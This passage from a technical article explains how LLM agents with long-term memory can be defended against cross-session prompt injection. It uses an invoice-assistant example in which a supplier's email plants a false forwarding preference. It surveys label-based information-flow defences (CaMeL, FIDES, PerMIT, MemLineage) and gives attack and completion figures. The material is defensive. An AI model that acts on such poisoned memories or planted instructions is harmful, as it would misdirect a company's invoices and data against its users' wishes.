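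The researchers should calculate recall separately for threats that involve memory. If the system has 20 real threats, four of which involve memory, a team that found 15 of the other 16 and none of the four would have a recall of 75% overall and zero for memory. The researchers should also record whether each team proposed a control that stops the attack.

Another group could use ordinary STRIDE plus one extra question: whose text can influence each data store? If that group did as well as the teams using a full extended method, most companies would have little reason to learn a new framework.

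## Enforcing the boundary with labels of origin

A team that asks whose text can influence each data store will find that suppliers can influence the invoice assistant's long-term memory. The application therefore has to know, each time it uses a note, whether a supplier's text went into it. A label of origin, attached to a piece of text, records where the text came from and how far it may be trusted. Ordinary code outside the model attaches the labels, passes them on and checks them, so the wording of an email cannot change the result of a check. Security researchers have studied this approach, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

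### The rule over two sessions

Give text from the developer and the clerk a trust value of 1, and text from outside the company a value of 0. As before, a context window takes the lowest value among its sources, and anything the model generates from it inherits that value. An action a may run only if

min { trust(s) : s is a source in the window } ≥ required(a).

Suppose sending mail requires a trust level of 1 and answering the clerk requires 0. In session 1, the window holds the system prompt, the clerk's question and the supplier's email, so its trust level is min(1, 1, 0) = 0. If the model tries to forward an invoice straight away, the tool runner blocks the call. The memory writer reads the same text when the session ends, so its note about the clerk's supposed forwarding preference also gets a trust level of 0.

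In session 2, the clerk asks the assistant to send an invoice to a customer, and the prompt builder adds the note. The outcome depends on what happened to the label in between.

| How the application handles the label | Trust of the window | Forwarding the invoice | A genuine note from the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores it with the note | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | Refused | Keeps its value of 1 |
| Drops it and trusts its own memory | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | Allowed | Counts as 1 |
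| Drops it and distrusts all notes | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | Refused | Counts as 0 and blocks sending |

Without a stored label, the application can stop the attack only by giving up the clerk's real preferences whenever it sends mail.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy of this kind stops a two-session attack on an email assistant. Under the policy, a session becomes untrusted once the agent reads the inbox or retrieves an untrusted memory, and it stays untrusted until it ends. During that time, every memory the agent writes is untrusted, and the agent cannot send anything. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent sent the attacker's email in session 2, that session must have been trusted. But the attack works only if the agent retrieves the poisoned memory in that session. The agent wrote that memory after reading outside mail, so the memory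 is untrusted, and retrieving it would have made the session untrusted.

The proof assumes that no label goes missing. In tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the policy reduced the attack's success rate from 80–100% to zero on all four memory systems. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same policy with four other models. The attack never succeeded with three of them, but with GLM-5 it succeeded 10% of the time on two of the memory systems. Either a label went missing or the two teams counted success differently.

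### CaMeL

CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, keeps the model that makes decisions away from outside text. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to the purchasing manager.

1. A planning model reads only the clerk's request and writes a program that fetches the email, summarises it and sends the result to the manager.
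2. An interpreter runs the program and puts the email in a variable. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary into another variable.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels on each value against a policy, and it can ask the user to confirm.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as isolating control flow from data flow. The supplier's email can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a recipient, because the planning model chose the recipient before the email was opened.

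CaMeL makes an assistant less flexible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. If the clerk asked the assistant to read the email and do whatever it reasonably requires, CaMeL could not plan the task in advance. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this type, including CaMeL, reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of tasks in which each step depends on the last. CaMeL completed none of them without human help.

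CaMeL also treats the user's request as fully trusted. If the invoice assistant's prompt builder placed unlabelled notes next to the clerk's request, the planning model would treat the supplier's false preference as part of it.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model read outside text when necessary, then restricts what the agent can do afterwards. Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people allowed to read every source may read it.

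When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether adding it to the conversation would lower the trust of the context. If so, it stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can put a question about the contents to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable with the same label.
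- It can open the variable, which makes the whole context untrusted.

A policy engine checks the labels before every tool call. It allows actions with consequences only when the context is trusted, and lets data go only to people entitled to read it.

FIDES can also limit the quarantined model to a fixed type of answer. The invoice assistant could ask it whether a supplier's email requests a copy of an invoice and accept only yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is unlikely to carry an attack, so the policy may let the agent act on it. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

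They ran 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o. Excluding cases they considered misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with the policy checks turned off. With the checks on, they counted none against either agent. Hiding text in variables therefore adds little security beyond the checks. It mainly helps the agent complete more of its tasks, as the completion rates without an attack show.

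| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel because most travel tools were allowed in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle variables better, but they would not remove every failure. Many of the banking tasks, like much of an accounts department's work, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy exists to prevent.

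### Labels in long-term memory

FIDES keeps its labels only while the agent is running. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast in one session and copies it into a report in another. FIDES has information only from the second session, so it cannot connect the report to its source. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, detects the flow because it stores the labels with the memory and recovers them at retrieval.

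Storing labels is harder when a model rewrites the text first. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several places to intervene. In their malicious cases, a model summarises outside text into a memory, and the agent retrieves it in a later task as if it were the user's own history. The table gives the share of 30 such cases in which the agent carried out an unauthorised action.

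| What the application does | Memories by Qwen2.5-3B | Memories by Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 100% |
| Looks for signs of origin in the finished memory | 86.7% | 100% |
| Has the model mention the origin in the memory's text | 96.7% | 100% |
| Checks authority before acting, without stored labels | 0% | 0% |
| Stores labels separately and checks them before acting | 0% | 0% |

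Checking without stored labels also blocked every legitimate action that the user had confirmed, while checking with them blocked none. This matches the worked example. Asking the memory writer to add a phrase such as "according to the supplier" doesn't work unless code outside the model acts on it, which is useful for developers to know because adding the phrase is the obvious easy fix.

The zeros follow almost directly from the rule when the labels are correct, so Xu and colleagues' tests with damaged labels are more informative about real use. When 20% of the origin records were missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Legitimate actions could also fail because the agent had to retrieve the user's confirmation before it could act. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, 79.4% of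 legitimate actions succeeded when the search returned ten memories and 99.0% when it returned twenty.

#### Summaries that mix sources

Suppose one summary says that the clerk wants totals in euros, which is true, and that the clerk wants invoices forwarded, which comes from the supplier. Under the basic rule, the whole summary gets a trust value of 0. Xu and colleagues label each claim separately:

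authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(o) : o is a source that supports the claim }.

The preference for euros then keeps the clerk's authority, and the forwarding claim gets the supplier's. To find the supporting sources, their system follows stored references or matches details such as an address, a file name or an account. If several sources match, it uses the least trusted. An outside email address is easy to match, but a vague preference with no such detail is harder and would more often end up with the lowest label.

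*MemLineage* instead records which earlier entries the model drew on for each new memory and estimates how strongly each one influenced it. If the estimated influence exceeds a threshold at every step back to an outside source, the new memory counts as untrusted and cannot justify a sensitive action. In a scripted test without a live model, this stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. In six AgentDojo banking cases, with the agent deliberately set up to be vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*.

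The threshold is the weak point, because the estimates can shrink as one memory leads to another. *MemLineage* models a chain in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a threshold of 0.30 that looks safe in a one-step test loses the label by the fifth step. The paper recommends 0.10 for chains of that length, although a lower threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

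### When nearly everything is untrusted

The invoice assistant reads suppliers' mail, so most of its sessions would end with a trust value of 0. Most of its notes would get the same value, including any that record a real preference the clerk mentioned in the same session. Retrieval then spreads the label further. If a share q of the notes is untrusted and a search returns k notes chosen independently, the chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With a fifth of the notes untrusted and eight results, that is 83%. New notes from sessions that retrieve an untrusted note are also untrusted, so q keeps rising.

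PerMIT, the system from Jiang and colleagues at AWS, addresses this by hiding untrusted memories the way FIDES hides tool results. The main model receives only a reference to each memory, and a quarantined model searches the contents. A value from an untrusted memory can reach a sensitive tool only after that exact value has been confirmed for that tool. Jiang and colleagues proved this property and checked the proof by computer.

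They also measured task completion on the seven kinds of task in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. When each model checked its own confirmation requests, PerMIT completed 83–93% of tasks on average, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded. The simple label policy completed 25–67% across the same models and the four memory systems. Most of the drop in task completion under the simple policy therefore comes from letting untrusted text into the main context, and an application can avoid much of that drop by keeping the text out.

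Kolluri and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the planning model information about the labels and policies. Their agent, Prudentia, can then choose steps that don't open variables unnecessarily. Using o3-mini on AgentDojo, it completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for an ordinary agent with labels.

### Users who approve without reading

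All these systems can ask a person when a check fails. The clerk then has to decide, and may approve requests out of habit. Labels reduce the number of requests. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. But Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always recognises an attack, so their results don't show whether people who see fewer requests read them more carefully.

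Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would be risky for the invoice assistant. A clerk who endorsed a supplier's email because the order details looked right would also endorse the sentence about forwarding invoices.

PerMIT's confirmations are narrower. Each one shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. The clerk would see an unfamiliar address, a request to send an invoice to a customer, and the name of the supplier whose email contained the address. An attentive clerk would have a good chance of noticing the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues also tested a gate that accepted everything, to represent the worst-case user. The attack still failed every time with two models and succeeded 10% of the time with the other two.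 They have not yet tested attacks that adapt to the model or person doing the checking.

A confirmation can create a lasting risk, because PerMIT lets the agent reuse a confirmed value with the same tool without asking again. The confirmation has no time limit and is not tied to a task. If a user carelessly confirmed the outside address, the effect would be much the same as that of the original poisoned note. The invoice assistant should tie each confirmation to one invoice or one customer.

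In a department that shares its memory, several clerks could confirm an entry before the others rely on it. PerMIT supports this, and in a simulation with 120 users it reduced the number of confirmations each user had to make by 38%. However, the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, and a supplier could try to cause this by sending every clerk the same plausible email.

### False facts that trigger no restricted action

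The rule controls the assistant's actions, but it usually doesn't restrict answering the clerk. If a poisoned note gives a false bank account, the assistant can repeat it and the clerk can make the payment by hand, even though the label was correct throughout and no check failed.

Planting a false fact may be easier than changing an agent's actions. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 486 attacks that crossed from one session to another, using five models. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time on average, compared with 35.5% for those that tried to change the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues left this kind of harm out of their evaluation of FIDES, where they did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer. They note that an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

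Showing the label with an answer is more practical than requiring a trusted context for answers too, because that requirement would prevent the invoice assistant from telling the clerk what a supplier had written. If an answer gives an account number "from the supplier's email of 3 March", the clerk can judge the source. The application still needs to compare account numbers with the company's verified list.

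A label doesn't make a trusted statement true, either. If the clerk pastes a supplier's paragraph into the chat, the application records the clerk as its author.

### Simpler controls

A full labelling system is a lot of work for a small team. Das and colleagues compared their label policy with three simpler restrictions on memory. Each cell gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, first the attack's success rate after 100 harmless sessions, then the average completion rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

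| Restriction | Mem0, which extracts facts | Search over past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 94% | 85%, 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | 10%, 76% | 5%, 89% |
| Store nothing after reading outside text | 5%, 66% | 5%, 71% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 20%, 79% | 30%, 89% |
| Label policy | 0%, 65% | 0%, 71% |

Storing only the user's messages is the best starting point for the invoice assistant. It removes most of the risk and keeps the preferences that the clerk types, but the assistant can no longer remember its own suggestions or useful facts from email, such as a supplier's new contact person. Das and colleagues expected this restriction to stop the attack completely, so the remaining 5–10% is a reason to test the implementation. The length limit is the weakest option. It had no effect on a memory that the agent edits itself, where the attack still succeeded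 85% of the time.

The other common controls act on notes that are already in the store.

| Control | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores for each source | Keeping outside notes away from tasks that send mail | Mixed summaries; a window that draws on both stores |
| Expiry dates | Poison that nobody notices | Harm before the date; copies with a later date |
| Review by the clerk | False claims about the clerk's own wishes | Plausible facts the clerk cannot check from memory |
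| Deletion | Poison that someone has found | Notes based on it; the original email |

Separate stores are a coarse form of labelling, in which a note's location records its origin. They are easy to build and audit, but they protect the assistant only if the prompt builder omits the outside store when the clerk asks to send an invoice. Loading both stores brings the context window's trust level back to 0.

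Expiry would have to be quick to make much difference. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the attack worked about as well after 100 harmless sessions as immediately, and a busy clerk could send dozens of invoices before a 30-day limit took effect. A new note based on an old one should also inherit its expiry date, because otherwise the agent can keep poisoned content past the limit by writing it down again.

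How easily a clerk can review memory depends on how the application stores it. A clerk can read a short list of preferences and will probably recognise a false one, especially if the list shows where each came from. A search index over thousands of conversation fragments has no comparable list to read. Torres and colleagues have a model review each entry again when the application retrieves it. This requires no effort from the clerk, but the model can miss a false entry that reads like a real one.

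The team has to delete the later notes and the original email too, and a record of descent like the one in *MemLineage* lets them find those notes. They should also use this record to find which messages the poisoned note influenced before it was deleted.
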